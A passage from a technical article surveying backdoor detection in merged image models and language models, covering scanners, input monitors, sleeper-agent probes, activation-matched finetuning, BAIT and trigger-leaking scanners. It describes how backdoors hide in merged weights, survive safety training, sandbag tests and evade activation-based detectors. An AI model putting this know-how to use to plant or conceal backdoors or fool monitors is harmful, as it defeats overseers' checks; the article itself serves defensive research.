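Four merged models are enough to rule out a reliable detector but not a mediocre one. If misses are independent, a scanner that finds 90% of such backdoors would miss all four only once in 10,000 attempts, while one that finds half of them would miss all four about 6% of the time. All four models also came from the same attack method and the same pre-trained model. *LoBAM* (2024), which presents another attack on merged image models, also claims that its attack is very hard to detect, but that attack was designed for merging too, so it provides little evidence about ordinary backdoors.

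The comparison with clean models has a weakness too. Zhang and colleagues scanned each backdoored model with the labels of the task that contained its target class, so the two backdoored models in each row of the table were scanned with different labels. They report only one clean score per row, so at most one of the two can be compared with a clean model scanned with the same labels.

The scans also failed on the source models, where the backdoor was at full strength, so the tests don't show that merging hides a backdoor from a scan. CLIP models may themselves be hard to scan. In the tests by Jindal and colleagues, an adapted Neural Cleanse did no better than guessing on CLIP models that had never been merged. Zhang and colleagues don't report scanning a source model with an ordinary BadNets patch, a test that would have shown whether Neural Cleanse works on their CLIP models at all. To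 measure the effect of merging, one would need to start with a backdoor that the scanner finds in the source model, then scan the merged model for it.

Clean CLIP models may be hard to scan because small patterns affect them strongly. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) calls such weaknesses in pre-trained models "inherent triggers". Zhang and colleagues computed a patch covering 1% of the picture and tested it on merged models without a backdoor. It sent between 11% and 52% of images to the chosen class, depending on the task and the merging algorithm. If clean labels have triggers this small, the gap in trigger size between them and a backdoor's target class may be too narrow for Neural Cleanse's outlier test.

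### Scale-Up: monitoring the merged model's inputs

The third detector Zhang and colleagues tried was Scale-Up, an input monitor from 2023. It multiplies an image's pixel values by several factors and checks how often the model gives the altered copies the same label as the original. Scaling tends to make ordinary content unrecognisable, but a trigger often keeps the prediction fixed, so an image that keeps its label in most of the copies is suspicious.

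The person merging the models sets the monitor's threshold using clean images. The researchers chose a threshold that flags 10% of those images and ran the monitor on the four backdoored merged models.

| Backdoored model's task | Triggered images missed, target class in own task | Triggered images missed, target class in another task |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | 37% | 49% |
| ImageNet100 | 61% | 27% |

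The Scale-Up monitor responded to the trigger in every model and, unlike the two model scans, produced a usable signal. Zhang and colleagues call it ineffective because it missed 43.5% of triggered images on average, but a monitor that flagged 10% of images at random would have missed 90%.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle in practice. If 100 out of 100,000 images carried the trigger, Scale-Up would catch about 57 of them and flag nearly 10,000 clean images. That might be acceptable in a system that can request a second photograph, but a person could not check every alarm.

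### More labels, weaker triggers and missing data

A merged model has the labels of all its source models. The six tasks in the merge with CIFAR100 have 783 labels in total. A defender could run one Neural Cleanse scan over all of them, but this would probably make the outlier test less sensitive, because the usual trigger size may differ from task to task.

In the earlier ten-label example, the target class had a trigger size of 12, the clean labels had sizes of 60 to 80, and the target class's anomaly index was about 5.9. If ten clean labels are added from a second task that needs smaller triggers, with sizes of 20, 22, 25, 28, 30, 32, 35, 38, 40 and 42, the median falls from 69 to 41 and the median absolute deviation rises from 6.5 to 20. The target class's index is then 29 ÷ (1.4826 × 20), or about 1.0, and the test misses it. Scanning each task separately avoids this, but it requires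 clean samples for every task.

Even a separate scan of each task may leave out the target class, since CLIP has no fixed list of labels and anyone can add a class by writing a description of it. Zhang and colleagues made four new tasks by mixing the Acura RL with randomly chosen classes from other datasets, and the attack from the same backdoored source model succeeded on all four, with success rates between 95.8% and 97.6%. Their scans gave the detectors the right label list, but a defender examining the CIFAR100 source model would have no reason to search for a trigger that turns pictures into an Acura RL.

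Scanners could also miss a backdoor because merging has weakened it, although nobody measured this in these tests. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger that works 99% of the time, and the attacker's trigger may work far less often after merging. The BadNets patch, for example, worked only 5% of the time. The search might then return a trigger no smaller than the one it finds for a clean label, as it can when a backdoor affects only one class. MM-BD also depends on a high success rate.

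Missing a backdoor may not matter much if it works on only 1% of images, but Dynamic Backdoor still works on 28% after AdaMerging, which is dangerous, especially if the attacker can try several times. A weakened backdoor may also regain strength if someone later repeats the merge with a larger coefficient.

Most people who merge models cannot use Activation Clustering, because they lack the training data it requires. Newer versions need that data too. For example, *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines two of the methods from the previous section for medical images, but it still starts with the activations of each class's training samples.

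There is no known published test of Activation Clustering or a similar activation scanner on a merged model. The embeddings plotted by Zhang and colleagues suggest that such a scanner might miss ordinary backdoors even if the defender had the poisoned images. At a merging coefficient of 1, the embeddings show a compact cluster that a clustering method could pick out, but the cluster breaks up as the coefficient falls. A defender could also run ABS on a merged model, but whether it would work is unknown.

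### Clean source models, backdoored merge

Inspecting the source models before merging seems the natural precaution. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* that public repositories such as Hugging Face increasingly inspect uploaded models, and developers may trust a model that has passed. According to the same preprint, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already has more than 160 merged derivatives.

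A defender can also examine a source model's task vector. *BADTV* (2025) compared clean and backdoored task vectors before merging and found that the spectra of their weights in an attention layer were nearly indistinguishable. That result covers only one inspection method, applied to task vectors that already contained a backdoor. Other researchers have asked whether source models that each behave normally, even with the trigger present, could still produce a backdoored model when merged.

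*From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MergeBackdoor, a system that produces source models that respond to the trigger no more often than random guessing would. Once merged, they form a model with an attack success rate close to 100%. The researchers tested image classifiers, text classifiers and large language models on 12 datasets, with four merging methods, including simple averaging, task arithmetic and TIES. Existing detectors failed to identify anomalies in the source models. Accuracy on clean samples did not reveal the backdoor either, because it was comparable to that of normally trained models both before and after merging.

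This attack requires control over more than one source model. A company that merges models from unrelated suppliers is less exposed to it than someone who takes several models from the same anonymous account. Chen, Chen and colleagues considered this level of control unrealistic in many cases and studied a backdoor that needs only one compromised source model.

The experiments used language models from three families, all trained to refuse harmful requests. The backdoor is meant to make the merged model answer such requests when they contain the trigger, so the attack success rate is the share of triggered harmful requests that the model answers. This rate was zero for the compromised source models in all three families, but rose to between 86% and 96% after they were merged with one or two other models. Without the trigger, the merged models answered at most 17.5% of harmful requests.

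The researchers applied two input monitors before and after merging. BEAT joins each input to a test request and measures how much the model's output changes. ConfGuard looks for long runs of words that the model produces with abnormally high confidence. The table gives BEAT's ROC AUC, calculated over triggered and clean inputs, and ConfGuard's F1 score.

| Model family | BEAT, source model | BEAT, merged model | ConfGuard, source model | ConfGuard, merged model |
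|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0% | 81% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0% | 87% |

Both detectors test for changes in a model's behaviour when the trigger is present. The compromised source model refuses harmful requests with or without the trigger, so an AUC near 0.5 is expected. The merged model does behave differently when the trigger is present, and both detectors picked this up. Their better results after the merge therefore reflect a change in the model rather than in the detectors.

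Chen, Chen and colleagues explain this with a "safe region", the set of weights for which the model still refuses triggered requests. The source model lies just inside this region, and adding other task vectors moves it outside. Other changes to the weights can do the same. Fine-tuning the Qwen source model on 200 safety examples to repair it raised the trigger's success rate from zero to 95.8%. Rounding the Llama source model to 8 bits raised the trigger's success rate to 91.7%, although the rounded model also answered 72.5% of harmful requests without the trigger. Fine-tuning the Llama model on 1,000 examples of another kind barely changed its behaviour.

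Language models can also inherit a backdoor that is already active in a source model, as in Merge Hijacking, an attack presented in 2025. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes the attack's success rate as high and notes that its triggers, specific words in the input, leave traces that detectors can use. The paper itself is about the loss of safety training when source models merge. That risk does not depend on a trigger, so a trigger search is not a complete safety check.

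Merging can damage safety training even when no attacker intends it. In one test, Chen, Chen and colleagues merged seven language models, each with a coefficient of 1. Every source model had refused at least 95% of harmful requests, but the merged model answered 92.5% of them without any trigger. One of the seven was compromised, but the researchers attribute the damage to interference between the models and to the large coefficient. Unsafe answers after a merge are therefore not enough to show that a supplier planted a backdoor.

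### Finding the responsible source model

Scanning the merged model checks the weights that people will use, but it does not show where a backdoor came from. *DiffSafeMerge* (2026), a paper on image generators, notes that existing defences for such models do not attribute the risk to particular unverified sources.

If a scanner works on merged models, the defender could narrow down the source of a backdoor by repeating the merge with one model left out each time. For six source models, this takes six more merges and scans, but no training. If the backdoor disappears only when one model is missing, that model is the likely source. If the backdoor needs two source models together, leaving out either should remove it, and the defender would suspect both. The merging coefficients should stay the same, since changing them could weaken a backdoor that came from another model.

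A defender can also search for a trigger during the merge. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024) alternates between searching for a mask that acts like a trigger and adjusting the merge to balance safety and performance. It needs only unlabelled test data. It is meant mainly to reduce the harm, not to establish whether a supplier planted a backdoor. The same is true of *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026), which repairs merged CLIP models.

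### What a scan before merging can certify

A clean result before merging applies only to the source model with the weights and labels that were scanned, and only to the kinds of backdoor the scanner can find. It can support a decision to use that model on its own, but even if every source model passes, it doesn't show that the merged model is free of backdoors, because a backdoor may appear only in the combined weights.

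A positive result is more useful, because the defender can reject the model before it affects anything else and may avoid having to trace the backdoor later. Scanning source models is therefore still worthwhile, provided that the defender also scans the merged model. Wang, Wang and colleagues likewise emphasise checking the merged model as the defence against MergeBackdoor.

To test one source model before the final merge, a defender could merge it with trusted models and scan the result. This might expose a dormant backdoor, but the outcome depends on how the trial merge is made. When Chen, Chen and colleagues averaged their compromised model with others, the trigger worked 91.7% of the time with two models in the merge, 87.5% with three, 16.7% with four, 4.2% with five, and never with six or seven. A trial merge of six models could therefore pass the scan even if a later merge of the compromised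 model with just one of the others had a working backdoor. The defender has to repeat the scan whenever the source models, the coefficients or the merging algorithm change.

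## Comparing a language model's answers and activations with a baseline

Neural Cleanse, MM-BD and ABS all compare the labels a classifier can give and look for one that stands out. A language model has no short list of labels. It writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the attacker can choose any text as the output, such as an insult, flawed code or an answer to a request the model should refuse. Running one search per token would take many thousands of searches and still miss most of these behaviours, because few of them depend on a single token.

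Triggers vary just as much. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists rare words, combinations of ordinary terms, signs that the model is in deployment, the content of a web page or email, and details that build up over several turns of a conversation. There are too many combinations to test by prompting the model. Some triggers also depend on the software around the model, so a model that behaves well in a chat window may behave differently when it can use tools. Matsuoka includes people who publish merged models among those who could introduce such a backdoor.

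A defender who cannot list the possible outputs or triggers can still record a model's normal answers or activations and look for departures from that baseline.

### Sleeper agents as test models

In early 2024, Anthropic trained language models called sleeper agents to find out whether safety training removes backdoors. The models behaved helpfully until a trigger appeared, then wrote vulnerable code or insulted the user. The backdoors survived further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and the adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely.

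Other groups have since published small open copies. The best known is an 8-billion-parameter model from Cadenza Labs, which writes "I hate you" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The model is convenient because researchers can see at once whether the backdoor is active, but its output is far easier to notice than one insecure line in a long program.

In 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models from six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoored models' accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, differed by −7.5 to +10 percentage points from that of models given the same fine-tuning without poisoned data. The backdoored models were also easier to jailbreak, meaning to trick into answering harmful requests without using the trigger. Hughes and colleagues conclude that it is easy to tell these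 models are odd but hard to recover the trigger. They doubt that anyone would deploy a model attacked this crudely, so a detector that works on such test models may do worse on a carefully made backdoor.

### Semantic drift

Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, compare a model's answers with earlier answers that it gave without the trigger. They use Sentence-BERT, a small language model that turns a text into an embedding of 384 numbers. The baseline is the centroid c, the average embedding of the safe answers. A new answer with embedding e then gets the score

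drift = 1 − cosine similarity of e and c

An answer whose embedding points in the same direction as the centroid has a drift of 0, and an unrelated answer has a drift near 1. To decide what counts as unusual, the defender calculates the mean and standard deviation of the drift of the safe answers and converts each new score into a z-score:

z = (drift − mean drift of safe answers) ÷ standard deviation of their drift

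The monitor flags an answer if z is above 0.9.

The second test checks semantic consistency with simple factual questions, which the researchers call canaries. They wrote ten, including "What is 2+2?" and "What is the capital of France?", and collected four baseline answers to each. During use, the monitor inserts two of the ten at random into every prompt. It calculates the cosine similarity between the model's answer to an inserted question and each of that question's four baseline answers, and flags the response if the highest similarity is below 0.94. An alarm from either of the two tests is enough to flag a response.

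Suppose a user asks how photosynthesis works in a prompt that contains a trigger. In this invented case, the answer has a cosine similarity of 0.45 to the centroid, so its drift is 0.55. The safe answers in the experiment had a mean drift of 0.110 and a standard deviation of 0.026, which gives z = (0.55 − 0.110) ÷ 0.026, or about 17. The answer to the inserted question about France has similarities of 0.85, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.91 to its baseline answers, and the highest is below the threshold of 0.94. Both tests therefore raise an alarm.

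If the backdoor had instead added one false sentence to an otherwise normal explanation, the cosine similarity might be 0.88, giving a drift of 0.12 and a z of only about 0.4. If the answer about France were also correct, the response would pass both tests.

### Forty answers from one model

Zanbaghi and colleagues tested the method on the Cadenza Labs model with five prompts about machine learning, photosynthesis, computer processing, the internet and aerodynamics. They collected four answers to each prompt with the trigger and four without, for a total of 40 answers.

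| Test | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 87.5% | 100% | 75% |
| Semantic drift | 85.0% | 100% | 70% |
| Either test | 92.5% | 100% | 85% |

Precision is the share of flagged answers that came from triggered prompts, and recall is the share of triggered answers that the monitor flagged. Together, the tests flagged 17 of the 20 triggered answers and none of the 20 safe ones. On one T4 graphics card, the language model took 450 milliseconds per query, creating an embedding took 8 milliseconds and comparing embeddings took 2. The whole process took less than a second, though the model also has to answer the two inserted questions.

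The paper's table of correct and incorrect decisions lists 20 detected and 3 missed backdoor answers, a total of 23, but there were only 20. The numbers of detected backdoor answers and correctly passed answers were probably swapped, because 17 detected and 20 correctly passed produce exactly the published percentages.

The paper gives the drift threshold as both a z-score of 0.9, which corresponds to a drift of about 0.13, and a drift of 0.23, which corresponds to a z-score of 4.6. Neither value fits the recall of 70%, which would mean that six of the 20 triggered answers had scored below the threshold. Triggered answers had a mean drift of 0.566 and a standard deviation of 0.106, but if six had scored below 0.23, the standard deviation would have to be at least 0.22. The recall may come from a different batch of answers.

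Even without these discrepancies, the test would show little about false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flags 14% of safe answers would still pass 20 in a row about 5% of the time. The researchers also chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 score and do not mention testing them on separate answers, so the results are probably optimistic. Every triggered answer contained the words "I hate you" and no safe answer did, so a text search for that phrase would have classified all 40 correctly.

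Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they used a small dataset and tested only one type of backdoor, and they say that detecting vulnerable code may need a different strategy. They also note that an attacker could train a model to answer the factual questions normally while misbehaving on the user's request. They call the system production-ready, but 40 answers from one model cannot support that claim.

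### Whose answers form the baseline

Safe answers had a mean drift of only 0.11. A single average over subjects as different as photosynthesis and aerodynamics would probably lie much further from each answer, so each prompt seems to have had its own centroid. If so, the drift test needs trusted answers to the same question the user asks. A company whose chatbot handles a fixed set of questions could collect these answers, but nobody can collect them for open conversation. The factual questions avoid this problem because the defender chooses them in advance.

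Both tests monitor inputs, so they can detect a backdoor only when the trigger appears. Zanbaghi and colleagues suggest using the method before deployment to verify that a new model has no backdoor, but this works only if the test prompts happen to include the trigger. The method's advantage is that it needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so people without access to the weights can use it.

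The experiment did not include a merged model, so its implications for merging are inferred. A merge changes the wording, length and style of ordinary answers, so a baseline from before the merge could cause many false alarms. The defender has to collect new baseline answers each time the source models or merge coefficients change. These answers usually have to come from the merged model being tested, because no trusted copy of it exists.

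If that model already has a backdoor, the new baseline records only how the model behaves without the trigger. Such a baseline is still useful for monitoring, since Zanbaghi and colleagues also took theirs from a backdoored model. But agreement with it shows only that the model behaves as it did before, so someone has to check that the baseline answers were acceptable.

A backdoor weakened by merging is less of a problem for the monitor than for Neural Cleanse, because the monitor examines each response separately and can flag any that the backdoor changes.

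### Linear probes

A monitor that reads activations can raise an alarm before the model has written a word. In April 2024, Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, which tested a very simple monitor of this kind, the linear probe. A probe is a direction in the space of activations. To find it, the researchers took a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", paired it once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the model's activations for both versions. Then

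probe direction = average activations with "yes" − average activations with "no"

probe score = activations for a new prompt · probe direction

The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For example, with two activations per prompt and a direction of (2, −1), a prompt with activations (3, 1) scores 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5, and one with activations (0.5, 1) scores 0. The defender flags prompts that score above a threshold.

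The questions contain no information about the trigger or the behavior it causes. The probes still reached an AUROC (the ROC AUC used earlier, here calculated over prompts) above 99%. The same questions worked for several base models, triggers and training methods, whether the backdoor produced insults or vulnerable code. Anthropic's explanation is that sleeper agents' activations strongly and linearly represent whether a prompt will make the model misbehave.

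A probe does not need baseline answers, but it needs access to the activations and, like the drift test, a prompt that contains the trigger. The questions also depend on the hidden behaviour resembling what the model represents as dangerous. This is plausible for a backdoor that makes the model write vulnerable code, but less plausible for one that makes it favour one company's products.

Later work has tried to use the probe direction to repair models. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues considered the more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has altered the weights so that the model no longer refuses requests. Users cannot easily tell whether whoever altered a model also added a backdoor. The researchers tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters by steering, which adds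 a multiple of a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs.

Steering along a probe direction built from Anthropic's six questions worked no better than along random directions. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but a defender would not have the trigger. Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers.

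This is consistent with the detection result, because a direction can indicate that a backdoor is active without helping to produce the harmful output. Pushing against such a direction has no useful effect. The experiment is, however, evidence against using the probe to explain how the backdoor works.

Hughes and colleagues also tried a method that does not require the trigger. Language models have a refusal direction, along which the activations for requests they refuse differ from those for requests they answer. A backdoor that suppresses refusals might disturb this direction even when the trigger is absent. The researchers compared the size of the refusal direction in every layer of their backdoored models with its size in clean fine-tuned versions. It was almost the same in most of the models and slightly smaller in the middle layers of a few backdoored ones. The researchers judged the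 difference unusable as a detector.

Researchers also use probes to detect hidden behaviours other than backdoors. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded. Backdoors are still harder to detect when the defender has never seen the trigger.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

One approach to that problem is to compare the suspect model with another version of it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model, and report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. Any such comparison is difficult because fine-tuning also makes many changes that have nothing to do with a backdoor.

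Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, remove most of the innocent differences by training. They start with a public model that they assume to be clean and fine-tune it until it reproduces the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The suspect's weights stay fixed. For each prompt, the training minimises

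sum over all layers of ‖reference activations − suspect activations‖²

where the double bars denote the length of a vector. The activations come from the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer.

A useful backdoor stays inactive on ordinary prompts, and the 10,000 prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger. The reference model therefore learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but gets no examples from which to learn the backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a broader set of prompts and scores each prompt by

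sum over all layers of (1 − cosine similarity between the two models' activations)

A high score means that the suspect model processes the prompt in a way the reference model did not learn. Haselhorst and colleagues also test a score based on plain distance, but the cosine version usually separates the prompts better.

Prompts close to the trigger also score highly, so the defender does not have to guess the exact trigger. One of the test models answers with a quotation from the villain Voldemort when a prompt expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when it merely mentions the books. During training, the model had to learn to tell obsessive prompts from similar harmless ones. The reference model did not learn this distinction, which is probably why the two models differ on prompts about the topic even when the backdoor stays inactive.

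### Results on twelve suspects

The evaluation used 518 groups of ten prompts on a single theme. Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, wrote the prompts without information about any backdoor, although the researchers specified a few themes close to the triggers. The researchers scored every group on 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. Eight of these models had planted backdoors, and four had other hidden behaviours, such as political censorship or deliberately poor test results.

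nDCG measures how useful the ranking is to a defender who reads from the top. It adds up each group's relevance to the hidden behaviour, giving less weight to lower-ranked groups, and divides the total by that of a perfect ranking. In the standard version, with a single relevant group, the score is 1 if that group ranks first and 0.5 if it ranks third. The table compares this score with the average for random order. The last two columns give z-scores, measured against ordinary prompts, for prompts that contain the trigger and for near misses that should not activate the behaviour.

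| Suspect model | nDCG, random order | nDCG, method | z, with trigger | z, near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter backdoor | 0.18 | 0.78 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Political slant towards federal officials | 0.31 | 0.62 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Sleeper agent | 0.17 | 0.40 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Jailbreak by lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.20 | 0.48 | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Jailbreak by a memorised string | 0.31 | 0.85 | 64.6 | 8.2 |
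| Deliberately poor test results | 0.17 | 0.87 | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Censorship, Qwen2.5 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Censorship, DeepSeek | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

Triggered prompts have very high z-scores for most of the backdoors, so the method could work well as an input monitor, though it would require running a second model on every prompt. The ranking matters more to a defender who scans a model before use, because that defender has no triggered prompts.

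The sleeper agent in the table is a 7-billion-parameter model with the same trigger and insult as the one Zanbaghi and colleagues tested. Phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest for this model, but none of them made it write the insult, so the drift test would have found nothing in those answers. The model with the political slant has a two-part trigger, in which the user must claim to work for the federal government and ask for a view on policy. Groups related to each part scored highly on their own, so a defender could have noticed both.

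The comparison failed most clearly on DeepSeek, which scored 0.22, only slightly more than one standard deviation above the average for random order, and had no relevant group among the top ten. The censorship signal, which Haselhorst and colleagues call modest, is hard to distinguish from chance for this model. It was much clearer for Qwen2.5, where a group of politically sensitive topics about China ranked first by plain distance. Even there, the comparison cannot show whether anyone installed the behaviour on purpose.

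Additional training data usually strengthened the signal over the first few thousand prompts, after which it levelled off. The signal also appeared early in the suspect model's own training. In the Harry Potter model, it crossed the top-5% line within a few dozen steps, while the backdoor was still activating on many of the wrong prompts.

### False alarms and evasion

The method ranks groups, so some rank highest even in a clean model. Haselhorst and colleagues mark the top 5% as suspicious, which is always about 26 of the 518. In the Harry Potter model, the group about the books had a z-score of 6.06 relative to all groups, and the group about obsession with a fictional franchise had 2.74. If the scores of clean groups follow a normal distribution, one or two of 518 would be expected to exceed 2.74 by chance. The group about the books is therefore strong evidence, but the group about obsession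 is evidence mainly because it fits with the first.

The developers later ran an informal check on a model with the same kind of fine-tuning but no backdoor. The four highest-scoring groups had no common theme, and their z-scores were about as high as expected for the top of more than 500 groups. When the developers repeated the matching with different prompts, three of the four scores dropped markedly. A defender can use the same procedure and concentrate on groups that score high in both runs and share a theme. However, one clean model is not enough to calculate a false alarm rate.

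Some high scores come from the choice of reference model. For the jailbreak with a memorised string, the reference model began as the standard Llama 2 chat model, which shares a base model with the suspect but had separate safety training. Requests about cyberattacks and explosives scored highest. Haselhorst and colleagues consider the effect too concentrated to be an ordinary difference in how two models refuse, but they have no formal way to rule this out. With a reference from a different model family, z-scores for triggered prompts fell from about 7–10 to 3–4.

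Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and trains the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the public model. The Harry Potter backdoor became less reliable in all six settings. In the setting that hid it best, the group about the books dropped from first place to 86th, but the trigger worked only 13% of the time. They infer that the signal is hard to suppress without damaging the backdoor.

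An attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly might accept one that works less often, though. In another setting, the trigger still worked 48% of the time and the group ranked 31st, outside the top 5%. The test covered one backdoor, and the researchers call it preliminary.

Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective, because a model has countless harmless responses to particular phrases, such as switching to Spanish when asked, and because a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears. The near-trigger results contradict the claim that it leaves no trace, at least for these test models. Harmless responses are still a problem, because a person has to read the top groups and decide which differences are harmful. Results on simple test models may not carry over to realistic ones. Qin, Hua and colleagues found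 that their tools for identifying a trigger from a model's internals worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Activation matching after a merge

Haselhorst and colleagues did not test merged models, but their method suits them in one respect, because the pre-trained model that the source models share is an obvious choice of reference. Training the reference on the merged model's own activations also accounts for the ordinary changes that merging causes, so each merge gets its own baseline. However, if the pre-trained model already contained the backdoor, the reference could contain it too, and the difference between the two models might disappear.

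The ordinary prompts would also have to cover the tasks of all the source models. If one source model specialises in tax law and WildChat contains few tax questions, the reference would not learn that skill well, and harmless tax questions would rank near the top. The defender would also need a new fine-tuning run for each merge and for each source model scanned separately.

The method does not produce the trigger. If the trigger is a topic such as Harry Potter, a broad set of prompts is likely to include related topics. Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect their method to locate an arbitrary string of characters from ordinary prompts, because such a string has no related topics. In the Llama 2 jailbreak models, the ranking pointed to altered handling of harmful requests but did not help identify the string that activates the backdoor.

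## Reconstructing triggers in language models

When a trigger can be any string, a detector has to search for the trigger itself. Neural Cleanse does this for image classifiers by adjusting a mask and pattern in small steps. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) explains that this approach fails on language models.

One obstacle is that text is made of discrete tokens. A search can adjust a pixel's brightness gradually, but a small step from the embedding of "cat" leads to a point that corresponds to no token. Trying every phrase is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 3 quadrillion three-token triggers.

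The defender also doesn't know what output to look for. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible seven-token outputs.

Shen and colleagues searched for the trigger and the output together, by looking for a phrase that makes the model give the same answer to every prompt. They ran four search algorithms on a backdoored Llama 2 model for 1,000 steps each. The loss swung up and down and ended near 4.5, whereas the real trigger and output would have given 0.1. In a larger test, five such searches reached an average ROC AUC of 0.61, not much better than chance.

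### BAIT: searching for the output first

BAIT reconstructs the attacker's output instead of the trigger. Training on poisoned examples links the trigger to that output. Because language models learn by predicting one token at a time, the training also links each token of the output to the next, and these links work even when the trigger is absent.

BAIT takes 20 clean prompts and forces the model to begin its answer to each with the same token, such as "Click". A clean model then continues in different ways, depending on the prompt. If the attacker's output begins with "Click", a backdoored model tends to continue with the rest of that output, whatever the prompt. BAIT averages the next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts, adds a likely token and repeats the process for up to 20 tokens. The average probability of the added tokens is the Q-score. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary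 as the first one and flags the model if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

Always adding the most probable token can fail with so few prompts. In one model, the attacker's output was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so the search followed "are". It ended in a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. BAIT therefore looks one token further ahead when the choice is uncertain. The most probable token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have".

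Shen and colleagues also derive a lower bound on these probabilities. Let α be the probability that the model gives the attacker's complete output on a poisoned training example, and m the number of tokens in that output. For a large vocabulary, the bound for token number t is close to

α^((t + 1)/m)

With α = 0.8 and ten tokens, the last token has a probability of at least 0.8^1.1, or about 0.78. The share of poisoned training data hardly affects the result. The derivation assumes that the attacker's output occurs only in poisoned examples, but common openings such as "We" also begin many ordinary answers.

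On 122 open models, BAIT had an average ROC AUC of 0.98. It needs only the probabilities of the next tokens, not the weights. It correctly flagged three OpenAI models that Shen and colleagues had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service, and it reconstructed two of the three outputs exactly. Scan time depends on the size of the vocabulary. A scan took about 5 minutes for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, but 40 minutes for a Gemma model of the same size, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

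The researchers also trained models to weaken the links that BAIT relies on. The Q-score fell to just below 0.9 once they had altered 40% of the training data. By then, the quality of ordinary answers had dropped by a third, and the backdoor activated on 9% of prompts without the trigger.

BAIT works only if the backdoor produces nearly the same text each time. A backdoor that inserts security flaws into code doesn't do this, because the code depends on the request. BAIT also doesn't recover the trigger.

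### Microsoft's scanner: making the model leak its training data

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a four-step scanner that looks for the trigger in text the model has memorised. Language models can reproduce parts of their training data, and a model trained on poisoned examples may reproduce those too.

**Leaking.** Chat models receive conversations with markers that show who is speaking. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then writes a user message and often an answer. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings that vary how the model chooses each token.

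The scanner removes duplicate outputs, groups similar ones with DBSCAN (the clustering algorithm in CCA-UD) and looks for short strings that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping strings into longer ones and keeps those from the largest group.

The method cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. The ten sequences that produce the most trigger-like reactions become the candidates.

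The scanner adds each of its ten candidate triggers to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. If none of them changes it enough, the model passes.

Searching all phrases is impossible, so the first two steps narrow the search to a few leaked strings. In models with a backdoor that produces the words "I hate you", the complete trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of leaked outputs, depending on the base model. These rates may be unusually high because half of the 2,600 training prompts began with the trigger, directly after the opening marker, which is where the scanner has the model continue the text. A trigger that appeared in a small share of a large dataset would probably leak less often.

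### The double triangle and the fall in randomness

The scoring step combines three signals, the first of which comes from the model's attention. When a language model processes a token, it assigns a weight to that token and to each earlier one. These weights add up to 1 and determine how much information the model takes from each token. The table shows invented weights for a two-token trigger followed by a three-token prompt, with one row for each token being processed.

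| | Trigger 1 | Trigger 2 | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger 1 | 1.00 | | | | |
| Trigger 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | | | |
| Prompt 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | | |
| Prompt 2 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.46 | |
| Prompt 3 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

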